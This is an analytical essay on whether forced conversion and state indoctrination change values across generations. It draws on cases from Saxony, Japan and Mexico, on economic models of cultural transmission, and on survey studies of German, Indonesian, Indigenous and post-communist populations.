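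By the time the government lifted the ban in 1873, after protests from Western countries, the hidden Christians' beliefs had changed. For families who had prayed in front of a disguised Mary for eight generations, the disguise had become part of the religion. According to kirishitan.jp, most hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church after the ban ended. Others refused to accept the missionaries' authority and kept the practices they had grown up with, and some became Buddhists or followers of Shinto. These last two groups don't fit the view that people simply go back to their true religion once the pressure lifts.

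Japan's hidden Christians are famous because they were so unexpected, but there were few of them. About 30,000 came forward after 1873. Common estimates put the number of Christians at around 300,000 before the worst persecution, when Japan had far fewer people. Even if both figures are rough, most Christian families seem to have lost their religion for good.

### Spanish America

In Mexico, Spanish friars baptised huge numbers of people within two decades of the 1521 conquest. The French historian Robert Ricard called this a "spiritual conquest" in 1933, borrowing the Franciscans' phrase, and judged it a success. The encyclopedia entry *Mesoamerican Religions* notes that since the 1970s scholars have disputed whether native peoples were spiritually conquered at all.

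The dispute is partly about why people accepted baptism. Crewe (2019), in *Bautizando el colonialismo*, attributes the first mass conversions to political opportunism, the violent destruction of temples and idols, and native leaders' search for protection. The friars offered to shield communities from settlers who killed, exploited and enslaved them. By the 1530s, many communities had concluded that joining the mission was the best way to save their lives and land, a reason that had little to do with believing in the Trinity.

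It is harder to tell how much of the old religion survived afterwards. Some priests thought nearly all of it had. In the seventeenth century Jacinto de la Serna, who made a career of investigating idolatry, was outraged to find people who passed as good Catholics keeping up the rites of their ancestors. He may have been right about them, but because he was looking for idolatry, he was unlikely to write about converts who had given up the old rites.

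Later historians have studied documents that native people wrote in their own languages. A review of James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* credits him with helping to develop this method and with challenging the old view that an inferior native culture gave way to a dominant Spanish one. In this newer account, the Nahuas, the main people of central Mexico, fitted Christianity into their existing habits. A town that once had its own god could adopt a patron saint in much the same way.

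The converts thought of themselves as Catholics and raised Catholic children, and their descendants stayed Catholic after Spain lost Mexico in 1821. A century later, when the Mexican government tried to enforce laws against the church, thousands of Catholic peasants took up arms to defend it. Few attempts to remake people's values have been passed on more successfully or lasted longer, though a strict friar would have called this one a failure because he wanted converts to give up their old religion entirely.

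### Whether a century of catechism worked

Lutheran pastors in Germany complained in much the same terms about their parishioners, whose families had been Christian for centuries. Martin Luther wanted people to understand their faith and live by it, but he did not trust parents to teach it. Strauss's *Social Function of Schools in the Lutheran Reformation in Germany* quotes him from 1524: "The common man can do nothing." Luther urged magistrates to open schools. In *Capturing Hearts and Minds in the German Reformation*, Strauss compares the reformers to the leaders of other young movements, who often turn to indoctrination when they fear their followers' first enthusiasm will fade.

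The churches checked the results by sending inspectors round the parishes. Goodale's *Luther as Agent of Change* recounts that Luther served on a committee that visited Orlamünde and Zahna in the 1520s. Decades later, inspectors were still meeting villagers who skipped sermons, could not recite the catechism and took their troubles to folk healers. In the 1970s Strauss used the inspectors' records to argue that the attempt to form a truly Christian people had failed, which is also how *Religious Instruction for Children and Adolescents in the Early English Reformation* (1984) sums up his verdict. His claim started a long debate.

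Strauss's critics replied that inspectors looked for faults, so they had little to record when a village's children knew their catechism. Results may also have varied by place, and Strauss may have relied on districts where the church was weak. Kittelson (1982), in *Successes and Failures in the German Reformation*, answered him with a report from Strasbourg.

The complaint about inspectors' bias is strong against any single report but weaker against a series. If inspectors asked the same questions for sixty years and kept finding the same ignorance, their bias alone would not explain the lack of improvement. But they might have become harder to please as the schools got better.

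Strauss also judged the reformers against their own very high hopes. Most of these villages remained Lutheran for centuries, even if many villagers could not have explained what Lutherans believed. The teaching seems to have given people a lasting religious identity without much of the understanding Luther wanted, and the friars' teaching in Mexico may have had a similar result.

### What the lasting conversions had in common

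Historians can compare the five forced or pressured conversions on a few conditions that might explain why some lasted.

| Case | Length of pressure | Birth and marriage | Refuge outside | Older customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxons | 32 years of war, then permanent Christian rule | Church | Lands to the north, during the wars | Harsh law softened in 797 |
| Egypt | About 1,200 years of poll tax | Law made children of Muslim men Muslim | Little used, since Copts had their own church | Christianity legal but taxed |
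| Spanish America | About 300 years | Church | Little, for most settled towns | Many absorbed into Catholic practice |
| Moriscos | 84 to 107 years | Church in public, family at home | North Africa | Banned, down to clothes and baths |
| Japan | About 250 years | Temple in public, family at home | None | Banned |

Time helps forced conversions become sincere, because people who remember the old religion die, but it does not seem to be enough. Saxon nobles were paying for monasteries within fifty or sixty years of the Saxons' forced conversion to Christianity, while some Japanese Christian families were still baptising their children more than two hundred years after Japan banned their religion.

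Birth and marriage rites seem to matter more to whether a religion survives. The communities that held on to their religion kept their own ceremony for newborns, so each generation learned which religion it belonged to. In Egypt a convert could not legally pass Christianity on. But the rites may partly be a result of commitment, since the families who risked a secret baptism were presumably the ones who cared most.

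A nearby refuge also seems to have helped Islam survive in Spain. Valencia's Moriscos could get help from North African corsairs, and Islam lasted better there than in much of Castile. Japan's Christians had no one to help them but still kept their faith, so a religion can survive without a refuge, at least in small, close-knit villages.

People may have accepted the new religion more easily when they were allowed to mix it with their old customs. A Nahua family could become Catholic and keep its language and its town's festivals, but a Morisco family that stopped praying towards Mecca would still be breaking the law if the grandmother spoke Arabic. Philip II's bans on so many customs that were not religious gave people who might have given up Islam a reason to defend it.

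Whether society accepted the converts may also matter. A century and a half after Charlemagne's conquest, a Saxon, Otto I, was emperor. A Morisco whose family had been Christian for just as long would not have been able to prove the pure ancestry that many posts required. Children have less reason to believe in the new religion if they will be treated as outsiders whatever they profess.

These conditions are hard to rank by importance because there are only five cases and about as many conditions, several of which tend to occur together. Historians also chose the conditions after they knew how each case had turned out.

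### Why lists of forced conversions overstate failure

People who argue that force cannot change belief often cite the Moriscos and the hidden Christians but seldom mention the Saxons, partly because the Saxons stopped describing their conversion as a defeat.

Rembold traces this change through successive accounts of the war. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard described a long and bitter war that ended when the Saxons gave in. Around 890 an anonymous Saxon poet reworked Einhard's account to stress that Franks and Saxons had become equals. By the 960s Widukind, a monk who shared the rebel leader's name, was calling the two peoples old friends and allies whom Christianity had made brothers. Saxon authors also adopted Charlemagne as their apostle.

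When a conversion lasts, the converts' descendants come to see the religion as their own tradition, and they have little reason to dwell on how they got it. When one fails, the survivors remember the persecution and their descendants commemorate it. Suppose that rulers forced twenty peoples to convert and that twelve of the conversions lasted, a success rate of 60 per cent. If nine of those twelve peoples now think of their religion as freely chosen, a historian who collects well-known forced conversions will find three successes and eight failures:

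3 ÷ (3 + 8) = 0.27, or 27 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the bias could clearly be large enough to make a method that usually works look like one that usually fails.

Whether a people counts as forcibly converted can also depend on who is telling the story, because a forgotten conquest can become a grievance again when someone finds it useful. In the early 1930s the Nazis made a hero of the rebel Widukind, called Charlemagne a butcher of Saxons and put up 4,500 stones for the dead of Verden. In 1935 Hitler decided that he preferred Charlemagne.

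Other errors can make forced conversion look more effective than it was. A king who baptised a few villages and died before he could build a church there may have left no record, so the lists will miss his failure. Historians may also credit force with changes that had other causes, such as trade, marriage or the attraction of the new religion. A forced conversion could usually last only if the government behind it survived or like-minded rulers followed. Charlemagne's successors in Saxony were all Christians. If a pagan king had driven the Franks out in 810, historians might now use the Saxons as a standard example of the failure of forced baptism.

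## How families pass on values and when pressure provokes resistance

The Morisco and Japanese families who kept a forbidden religion mostly taught it at home. A government can replace a teacher or close a church in a day, but children spend their first years with their parents, and few states have had enough officials to check what parents tell their children. Economists have a simple model of how home and the outside world together shape a child's values. It helps explain why families have so often been the main obstacle to attempts to remake people's values, and why some families gave in.

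### A model of home and outside influence

The model comes from Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. It divides a population into two groups, for example believers and unbelievers, and gives each child one parent. The parent passes on his or her own value with probability *d*, which is home transmission. If that fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, such as a teacher or a friend's father. This is outside transmission, and the chance that the adult is a believer is simply the believers' share of the population, *q*. A believer's child therefore grows up believing with probability:

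*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*.

From one generation to the next, the believers' share changes by:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (believers' *d* − unbelievers' *d*).

Suppose 20 per cent of families are believers, and that believing parents succeed 60 per cent of the time and unbelieving parents 30 per cent. The believers' share then rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 4.8 percentage points, to 24.8 per cent.

The growth comes from the unbelievers' children. Of the believers' 20 children, 12 take their parents' faith directly. The other 8 copy someone outside the home, and on average 1.6 of them copy a believer, so the believers lose about a third of their own children. But 56 of the unbelievers' 80 children also copy someone outside the home, and on average 11.2 of them copy a believer, which more than makes up for the loss.

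If those success rates never changed, the believers would eventually take over, or die out if the unbelievers had the higher rate. Yet many real minorities have survived for centuries without taking over. Bisin and Verdier argue that this is because parents adjust how hard they work to pass on their values.

### Why threatened parents may try harder

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they want their children to do well but can only judge this by their own values. A devout mother would think her son worse off as an atheist, even if he were content. She can make him less likely to become one by spending more time with him, moving to a neighbourhood of fellow believers or choosing a religious school. These all take time, money or effort, so how much she does depends partly on what he would pick up without her help. Where nearly everyone believes, she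 can do much less because he can pick up the faith from neighbours.

Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, restate the model in a form where each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If *v* is how much parents mind their child turning out differently, and *q* is their own group's share, their success rate is:

*d* = *v* × (1 − *q*).

The success rates in the example fit this formula if *v* is 0.75 for believers and 1.5 for unbelievers. The unbelievers care twice as much but try half as hard, because most of the people their children meet are unbelievers anyway. As the believers' share grows, they try less hard and the unbelievers try harder. The two success rates meet at 50 per cent when believers make up a third of the population, and the shares then stop changing.

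The formula also shows how pressure can backfire. Suppose a government halves the share of believers among the people a child might copy, from 20 to 10 per cent. Parents with a *v* of 0.75 raise their success rate from 60 to 67.5 per cent, and the chance that their child believes rises slightly, from 68 to 71 per cent. Parents with a *v* of 0.4 also try harder, but not enough to offset the loss, and their child's chance falls from 46 to 42 per cent. Under this formula, pressure strengthens the old value only in families where parents already succeed more than half the time, and weakens it in other families even though those parents also resist.

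The exact tipping point depends on how quickly extra effort gets harder for parents, and nobody has measured *v* in a real family. Parents may also react in the opposite way. A father may feel that teaching his daughter to pray is worthwhile only if she has a congregation to join, so he gives up when the church closes. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural complementarity, and show that it pushes a population towards a single set of values. The model allows for both kinds of parent, so only evidence can show which kind a government faces.

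### Schools, parents and the state

Bisin and Verdier's child copies an adult at random, but the organisers of a value-remaking project try to control whom children can copy. A simple extension of the model illustrates what this can achieve. Suppose that the state supplies a share *s* of all outside influences and that every one of them teaches unbelief. A believer's child then believes with probability:

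*d* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*) × *q*.

The table gives the share of children who believe after one generation, if everyone believed at the start (*q* = 1).

| State's share of outside influences | Parents succeed half the time (*d* = 0.5) | Parents rarely succeed (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 80 per cent | 60% | 28% |
| All | 50% | 10% |

A government that controls 80 per cent of outside influences would gain only ten percentage points by taking over the rest, but 32 points by frightening parents until they rarely passed on their faith. Silencing parents does nothing by itself, as the top row shows, because children can still learn the religion from everyone else. Silencing parents can therefore matter as much as controlling schools, or more, but only once the state has displaced many of the other people who would teach the old values.

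East Germany's rulers weakened religion at home as well as in public, since most of the parents who sent their children to the *Jugendweihe*, the state's secular coming-of-age ceremony, also stopped praying with them. The Soviet campaign against religion had much less success in homes where a grandmother could teach the children the faith.

Belief declines further in the next generation. If the state keeps its 80 per cent and unbelieving parents make no effort of their own, the share of believers falls to about 38 per cent in the first kind of family and 8 per cent in the second. Even stubborn parents succeed less often, because their children meet fewer believers elsewhere. Japan's hidden Christians had almost no support from outside their villages. If parents passed on their faith nine times out of ten and nobody else helped, only 43 per cent of their descendants would still have it after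 eight generations.

These figures are too simple to describe any real country. A child usually has two parents, who may disagree, and the child may rebel against both. The state's influence outside the home can also frighten parents into silence, so the two quantities aren't independent.

### Chinese landlords' grandchildren

China's Communists tried to stop some families from passing down their advantages as well as their values. During the land reform around 1950, officials sorted rural families into classes and took land from those they labelled landlords. In the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the party closed schools and universities for long periods and discriminated against people from "bad" class backgrounds, including children born after their families had lost their property.

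*Persistence through Revolutions*, by the economist Alberto Alesina and his co-authors, uses archival records and household surveys to follow such families over three generations. The revolutions made people more equal for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more than others of their generation and have had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. They also hold somewhat different views, being more individualistic, less troubled by inequality, more favourable to markets and more likely to think that hard work leads to success.

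The families had lost their land and the schools had taught the opposite, so the obvious explanation is that parents and grandparents passed those attitudes on. The evidence isn't conclusive, because richer people in many countries approve of markets and believe in hard work. The grandchildren may have regained the family's position through useful relatives or a respect for education, and then adopted opinions that suited it. Either way, the families could still pass on attitudes or advantages after having their property confiscated and being publicly insulted for decades.

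### The bans on German in American schools

The Chinese study shows that families' values can outlast pressure to change them, but not that the pressure strengthened those values. The best evidence of backlash comes from the United States, where several states tried to make the children of German immigrants more loyal Americans.

Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States, and with their American-born children they made up more than a tenth of the population in 1900. They ran hundreds of religious schools that taught in German, and public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis offered half the day in German to attract them. Most other Americans thought they were hard-working and fitted in well.

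That changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. A mob in Illinois hanged a German-American named Robert Prager, and the governor of Iowa wanted only English spoken on trains and over the telephone. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states barred elementary schools from teaching in foreign languages or teaching the languages at all. Unlike most earlier laws, these also covered private schools. The Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on private schools in 1923, but most religious schools never went back to teaching in German.

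Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, studied Indiana and Ohio, whose school language bans had named German specifically. She traced children of German parents who lived near those states' borders in 1920 through later censuses and Second World War army records. She then compared people young enough to have been at school under the bans with slightly older people, and tested whether the two groups differed more than the same age groups in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws.

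The children affected by the bans grew up more attached to their German identity. They were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the army. They also gave their own children more distinctly German names, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The estimates come from a working paper, and a later summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, puts the effect on marriage at only about one percentage point. Fouka (2020), the published version of the study, still reports that the bans made people more likely to marry other Germans and less likely to volunteer. Indiana and Ohio may also have been more hostile to Germans in ways that schoolchildren noticed most. Fouka argues against this because most Midwestern states had similar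 campaigns against the German language, and the outcome often depended on who happened to run the state's schools.

#### What the parents did

The pattern of the backlash fits the model fairly well. It was weaker, and sometimes reversed, among children with only one German parent, who presumably heard less about being German at home. It was stronger in counties with few Germans, where parents could not rely on a child's friends to speak the language. It was also stronger where many people were Lutheran, because the church was mostly German and strongly emphasized German schooling.

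*Nation Building and AI* (Fouka and Reich, 2024) gives more direct evidence from the churches, reporting that more children attended Lutheran Sunday schools after the bans. Parents who could no longer get German lessons on weekdays seem to have found some of what they wanted in Sunday schools, which the laws still allowed.

The bans had no clear average effect on assimilation among people of German descent. But they widened the gap in assimilation between people with two German parents and people with one, which a government looking only at the average would have missed.

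Laws that required English without singling out German seem to have done very little. A study summarised by SIOE found that immigrant children who did not speak English at home were no more likely to learn it, stay in school or serve in the war if they lived under such laws. The laws did improve literacy among some children, including those whose parents could not read. Children were learning English quickly anyway, so perhaps the laws had little left to change and gave parents little to resent.

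#### The same people gave way elsewhere

German immigrants in the United States sometimes responded to hostility by trying to assimilate rather than by becoming more German. Fouka (2019), in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?*, found that during the First World War many took American-sounding first names, gave such names to their children and applied for citizenship. They did so more in states where anti-German feeling was stronger.

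Those immigrants were adults who could be attacked or lose their jobs for seeming German. Changing a name or applying for citizenship gave them some protection, and they had to give up little of what they cared about at home. A father might name his baby William in 1918 and still send an older daughter to a German Sunday school. If many fathers did this, the names would be better evidence of outward compliance than of loyalty, and the backlash would appear only later, in whom the daughters married.

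### Indonesia's state schools

A government can also provoke a reaction without banning anything. In the mid-1970s Indonesia's secular government built 61,000 public elementary schools. According to *Islam and the State* (2020), an early draft of a study by Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, the programme was partly meant to build a nation and reduce the influence of religion, which the country's many Islamic schools had long taught.

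The later version, *Religion, Education, and the State* (Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, 2025), uses records of when and where nearly 220,000 secular schools and 160,000 Islamic ones opened. At first the programme seemed to work, because more children of primary age went to state schools. But Islamic organisations opened schools in the same places, funded by local contributions. Many pupils who finished primary school and wanted to continue studying went to Islamic secondary schools, and religious education grew overall.

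In places where the government had built more schools, its vote weakened too. Bazzi and colleagues also found that the Islamic schools founded in response had more distinctively religious lessons, and that people who were children during the programme grew up more invested in religion than in the national identity.

Unlike in Ohio, the main obstacle here was an organised rival that could open its own schools, though parents may have helped by choosing and paying for them. In the extended model's terms, the government had assumed that building schools would raise its share of outside influences, but the mosques prevented this. The new state schools even gave their competitors more potential students, by producing far more children with a primary education.

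Religion gained ground in many Muslim countries in those decades, so Indonesia's Islamic revival was not only a reaction to the school programme. A nationwide revival would not by itself explain why the government lost more support where it built more schools, but it may explain why Islamic organisations had the money and teachers to respond so well.

### The boarding schools for Indigenous children

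The governments of the United States and Canada went further than any of these and took children from their families. From the late nineteenth century, both sent large numbers of Indigenous children to boarding schools, many run by churches, that were meant to replace the children's languages, religions and ways of life. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1879, described his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

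School staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Some children did not see their parents for years. Officials could withhold food rations from families who refused to send their children, and in 1895 the army imprisoned 19 Hopi men on Alcatraz, partly for resisting the schools. The parents were often as determined as the German Lutherans, but they had little chance to teach children who lived hundreds of miles away.

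In the extended model, this amounts to lowering *d* almost to zero while the state supplies nearly all the outside influences. The schools also made pupils less likely to pass on their culture later, even when nobody was stopping them. After returning home, many could no longer talk easily with their grandparents. Others still knew their language but chose not to teach it, because they did not want their children to be punished as they had been.

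In Canada's 2021 census, only about 13 per cent of Indigenous people said they could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. The schools can't account for all of that loss, because epidemics, the seizure of land and laws against traditional ceremonies also broke up communities, and people needed English or French to find work. But few other policies were aimed so directly at stopping parents from passing their language on to their children.

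About 150,000 children went through the Canadian system, where many suffered hunger, beatings and sexual abuse. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission identified about 3,200 deaths and thought the true number was higher. In 2015 it called the system cultural genocide. A US government investigation had confirmed at least 973 deaths in the American schools by 2024.

Even so, the schools did not produce the people their founders wanted. They did far more to destroy Indigenous languages than to create loyalty to the governments that ran them. They also brought together children from dozens of nations who until then had little in common except how the government treated them. Some former pupils became leaders of the Society of American Indians, which campaigned for Indigenous people's rights from 1911.

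### When people resist and when they give way

Parents' commitment to the old value seems to matter a great deal. In Turkey, a reform that made education secular left the children of religious parents with stronger religious identities, according to research that Fouka and Reich summarise. They take this and the German bans as signs that backlash is more likely when a group's identity is strong or when the state's values are far from the group's. That agrees with the model, where only the more committed families overcompensate. This pattern is hard to use for forecasting, because governments often discover how much people care about a custom only after banning it.

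What people stand to gain also matters. In nineteenth-century France, a Breton farmer who disliked French might still have wanted his son to learn it and get a government job. The Guizot law of 1833 required towns and villages with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school, which taught in French at a time when many people spoke something else. Researchers compared places just above and just below that limit and found that the schools spread French and strengthened people's identification with France, with effects that lasted into the second half of the twentieth century. The effects were larger where schooling was more useful, judging by how many children chose to attend and how soon local businesses adopted the steam engine.

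Such rewards work only if the state lets people receive them. A Morisco could learn Spanish and go to Mass every week and still be turned away for his ancestry. Fouka and Reich describe a more generous policy in Germany, which gave some immigrants' children citizenship at birth. Those children became more trusting and cooperative in class. Fouka (2023) concludes in the slides *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* that assimilation is more likely to succeed when its goals are attainable, the returns are high and the authorities enforce it strictly.

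The advice to enforce strictly needs qualifying. Part of the evidence for it is that French schools had more effect where there were more local notables to supervise and fund them, and where most priests had sworn loyalty to the state. But those places may have had better schools, or priests who agreed with the lessons. Philip II's enforcement of his bans on the Moriscos of Granada led to a war. Harsh penalties probably work better when they also remove the places where people could keep up the old ways, as the boarding schools did. If families still have a Sunday school or a sympathetic priest, they may mainly see punishment as an attack on their identity.

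Parents can resist in ways other than teaching children more at home. In 2012 the government of Hong Kong proposed lessons in "Moral and National Education", which opponents saw as pro-Chinese indoctrination. It shelved the plan after street protests. Fouka and Reich cite a theory that groups who dislike what schools teach may pull their children out, let them sit through lessons without taking much in, or organise against the policy. Parents in Hong Kong could organise without going to prison. Under a harsher government, having children sit through the lessons without taking much in may be the only safe choice, and to an inspector it would look much as if the lessons had worked.

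## Whether taught values outlast the regime that taught them

While a regime is in power, an inspector can't easily tell pupils who believe what they are taught from those who only go along with it. Once the regime falls, the two groups should start to behave differently. The evidence so far conflicts. Some Nazi anti-Semitism and most East German irreligion outlasted the governments that taught them, while hardly any former Soviet citizens still called themselves atheists after 1991.

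The best series of measurements concerns the belief that the state should look after people who fall on hard times. East Germany's Communists taught this belief for forty years, and researchers could still compare easterners with westerners 27 years after reunification.

### East Germans and the welfare state

The German Socio-Economic Panel is a large survey of the same households every year. In 1997, 2002 and 2017, its interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, sickness, old age, a need for care, and supporting a family. The possible answers were only the state, mostly the state, a mixture, mostly private forces and only private forces. Here, "pro-state" means either of the first two answers, and "East German" means anyone who lived in the East before reunification, wherever they live now.

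Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the first two survey rounds. East Germans were clearly more pro-state than West Germans in similar circumstances, but the gap shrank between 1997 and 2002. They calculated that if it kept shrinking at that pace, East and West Germans would hold the same views within 20 to 40 years.

The answers from 2017 make that forecast look optimistic. In 1997 the gap was between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points, depending on the situation, after adjusting for age, income, education and other differences. It narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points in the five years to 2002. By 2017 it had narrowed by 4.4 to 11.5 points in total, so the next fifteen years added little except on unemployment. On sickness, for example, the gap closed by only 1.5 points between 2002 and 2017, or 0.1 points a year, and 9.8 points remained. At that rate, the years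 still needed are:

9.8 ÷ 0.1 = 98.

The same calculation gives 144 years for old age and 208 for people who need care, but only until 2025 for unemployment. These estimates are no more reliable than the original forecast, because both extend a straight line through two surveys. Except on unemployment, the change after 2002 is too small to distinguish from no change.

Few individuals seem to have changed their minds after 2002. Among all respondents, the gap on unemployment narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017, but among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years it narrowed by only 0.5 points. Most of the remaining narrowing occurred because younger Germans, whose views differed less, replaced older ones.

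The gap also narrowed partly because West Germans became more supportive of state provision in all five situations between 1997 and 2017. East Germans became less supportive until 2002, then more supportive again in every situation except unemployment. By 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for the unemployed, and 48 and 35 per cent respectively thought it should support families. The narrower gap therefore doesn't by itself show that East Germans abandoned what they had been taught, since West Germans were also moving towards that view, though presumably not because the East German government had taught it.

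#### Children of a country they never knew

Parents have often been the main obstacle to attempts to remake people's values, but here they seem to have preserved the results of one. The 2017 survey included more than 850 people born between 1990 and 1999, who were too young to have known a divided Germany. Those with at least one parent from East Germany leaned more towards the state in all five situations, though the difference was statistically clear only for families and old age. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference. Parents' answers helped predict their children's in both East and West, and fathers' views mattered as much as mothers'.

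This looks like parents passing on values at home, but the sample is small for testing that. Most people born in the East have eastern parents, so it is hard to separate the family's influence from the neighbourhood's.

### Whether Communism caused the gap

Becker and colleagues extend their doubts about the German comparison, over pre-war regional differences and selective emigration before 1961, to political preferences.

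Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln give two replies. First, the gap between East and West Germans grows with the time people spent under Communism. Older East Germans are more pro-state than younger ones, while older West Germans are less pro-state than younger ones. Second, individual East Germans moved closer to western opinion after 1997, which would be odd if they had simply inherited their views from an old regional tradition.

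The pattern by age is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who fled before 1961 belonged to the older generations. If the emigrants were unusually hostile to the state, the people they left behind would stand out most in those same generations. But a gap also exists among people born after 1960, who were too young to have fled. Emigration could explain that gap only if their parents were an unrepresentative group and passed on their views.

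The change in individuals' views is better evidence that the system had shaped those views, but it can't show what caused the part of the gap that remained.

Some of the gap may also reflect people's needs rather than their values. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an early version of the study, attributes about a third of the gap to the East having become poorer, which meant that its people gained from redistribution. Adjusting for unemployment in each German state also reduces the estimated effect of an East German background by about a quarter to a third. The panel first asked the question in 1997, after many East Germans had lost their jobs in the rapid privatisation. Their support for state help for the unemployed could have come from what they were taught under communism or from losing their jobs after it ended.

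### Lessons or daily life

Even if Communism did make people more pro-state, its teaching may not have been the cause. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggested that East Germans might have absorbed the party's doctrine or just become used to a large public sector. A government hoping to repeat the result would need to know which of these caused it, because it is much easier to copy lessons than a whole economy.

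East Germans were also more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions, rather than effort, determine how well people do. NBER quotes the two economists calling this belief a basic tenet of Communist ideology, which supports the explanation that people were taught it. But they could also have come to believe it from living in an economy where party membership helped a career.

In 2018 the panel asked East Germans about their lives before reunification, and their answers suggest that daily life did more to shape their views of the state. About a fifth had belonged to the ruling party or worked in a sensitive public job, and slightly more had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. The regime's supporters tended to be the most pro-state in 1997, but its opponents were also more pro-state than West Germans, clearly so in four of the five situations.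 Even people who had opposed the party had apparently come to expect some of what it provided. However, they were describing events from nearly thirty years earlier, and some may have remembered opposing the regime more than they did.

#### Living through Communism

*Communism's Shadow* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2017) uses the World Values Survey to compare people in post-communist countries with people elsewhere. Those in post-communist countries were less supportive of democracy and markets and more supportive of state welfare.

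They considered two explanations. People might hold these views because they live in post-communist countries, which may be poor or badly governed, in which case anyone else living there would think the same. Or they might hold them because they lived through Communism. In ZOiS's *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview with both researchers, Tucker explains that the reason affects how long the views should last. Views that come from current conditions should change when conditions improve, while views from past experience may fade only as one generation replaces another.

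Pop-Eleches and Tucker adjusted for each country's pre-Communist history, population, economy and politics, but the differences never disappeared. The differences were also larger among people who had lived under Communism for longer. They could separate the effect of years under Communism from the effect of age because people kept ageing after the regimes fell, and because Communist rule lasted about 45 years in most of Eastern Europe but 70 in the older Soviet republics.

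The size of the effect depends on which people are compared. In an earlier study of 14 countries, *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (2014), Pop-Eleches and Tucker counted the years each person had lived under Communism from the age of six. Thirty more years were associated with support for democracy that was half a standard deviation lower, a moderate difference. When they compared only people in the same country and survey year, the difference was about 60 per cent smaller. East Germany was the only country where longer exposure was not associated with weaker support for democracy. They suggest that access to West German television may be part of the reason, which would fit the view that attempts to remake people's values need to keep out competing ideas.

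#### Testing the teaching explanation

If schools were the main way Communist regimes instilled their values, years under Communism should have affected people's attitudes more in childhood than in adulthood. Pop-Eleches and Tucker tested this in two studies and got opposite results. In their 2014 article, childhood exposure had the stronger effect on attitudes to both democracy and capitalism. In their 2017 book, adult exposure had the stronger effect. Childhood exposure had no effect on attitudes to democracy and about half the effect of adult exposure on attitudes to markets and welfare. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest in the book that adults may have needed to adopt the regime's values to get on in life. That is plausible, but because their two studies conflict, it remains unclear whether childhood or adult exposure matters more.

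The 2014 article also compared different kinds of Communist rule. Pop-Eleches and Tucker expected the Stalinist years to have had the strongest effect, because propaganda was more intense and more of the people delivering it believed it. Instead, the effects were stronger for the less violent hardline years that followed, and for the later period when most party members had joined for their careers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more fervent teaching has a stronger effect. But Stalinism may have persuaded some people and repelled others, leaving little effect on average.

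Communist governments officially supported the equality of men and women, but post-communist citizens are no more in favour of it than people elsewhere, and may be less so. Pop-Eleches and Tucker point out that the official position did not match most people's experience, since women went out to work while family life and political leadership remained traditional. Schools came closer to practising equality, and childhood exposure to Communism was associated with more support for it, while adult exposure was associated with less.

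By contrast, communist governments largely provided the state welfare they promised, and the post-communist preference for it barely declined over two decades. People probably kept this value partly because they had benefited from welfare. But welfare was also popular in its own right, and no government after 1989 tried to teach people that the old and sick should fend for themselves. Pop-Eleches and Tucker acknowledge that four topics are too few to show why some attitudes lasted and others did not.

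#### Values that grew stronger afterwards

Some of these attitudes became stronger after Communism fell. Less than six months after the Romanian dictator Ceaușescu lost power, most Romanians voted for what Pop-Eleches and Tucker call a thinly disguised successor to his party. Across the region, distrust of democracy and markets grew during the early years of the transition and began to ease only after 2000. In Germany, surveys of the same people in 1994, 1998 and 2002 show easterners' views on both subjects moving further from westerners' views.

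Pop-Eleches and Tucker tested whether people held these views because they blamed democracy and markets for the economic collapse of the 1990s. They compared countries whose economies had grown by a quarter since 1989 with countries whose economies had shrunk by a quarter. In the early and mid-1990s, the economy affected attitudes to welfare more than people's age did. By the late 2000s, age mattered more. Even in the countries that had done well, people born between 1935 and 1944 were keener on state welfare than people of the same age elsewhere.

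The hard years may therefore have revived old beliefs rather than created new ones. Researchers cannot be sure, because most of the surveys began after Communism fell and there are few reliable earlier figures to compare them with.

### Re-educating West Germany

After 1945 the western Allies tried to undo the values the Nazis had taught Germans by re-educating them. Kater's *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* describes a mixture of denazification and political instruction, including in schools and universities. Giles, summarising work by Uta Gerhardt, writes that the Americans wanted to wipe out not only Nazism but also authoritarianism and "Junkerism", the outlook of Prussia's landowning nobility.

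The American military government (OMGUS) ran more than fifty surveys in its zone of Germany and West Berlin. In eleven of them between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of people called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, 41 per cent called it a bad idea and 12 per cent had no opinion. OMGUS's *Trends in German Public Opinion* reports that the share calling it a good idea averaged 52 per cent in 1947, two points higher than in 1945. *German View of Nazi-ism*, a June 1949 newspaper report in Papers Past, says that another military government survey found the share still rising.

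Young adults were the most favourable to National Socialism. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports that in August 1947, 68 per cent of people under 30 chose "a good idea, badly carried out" to describe it. None of them had been older than 15 when Hitler came to power.

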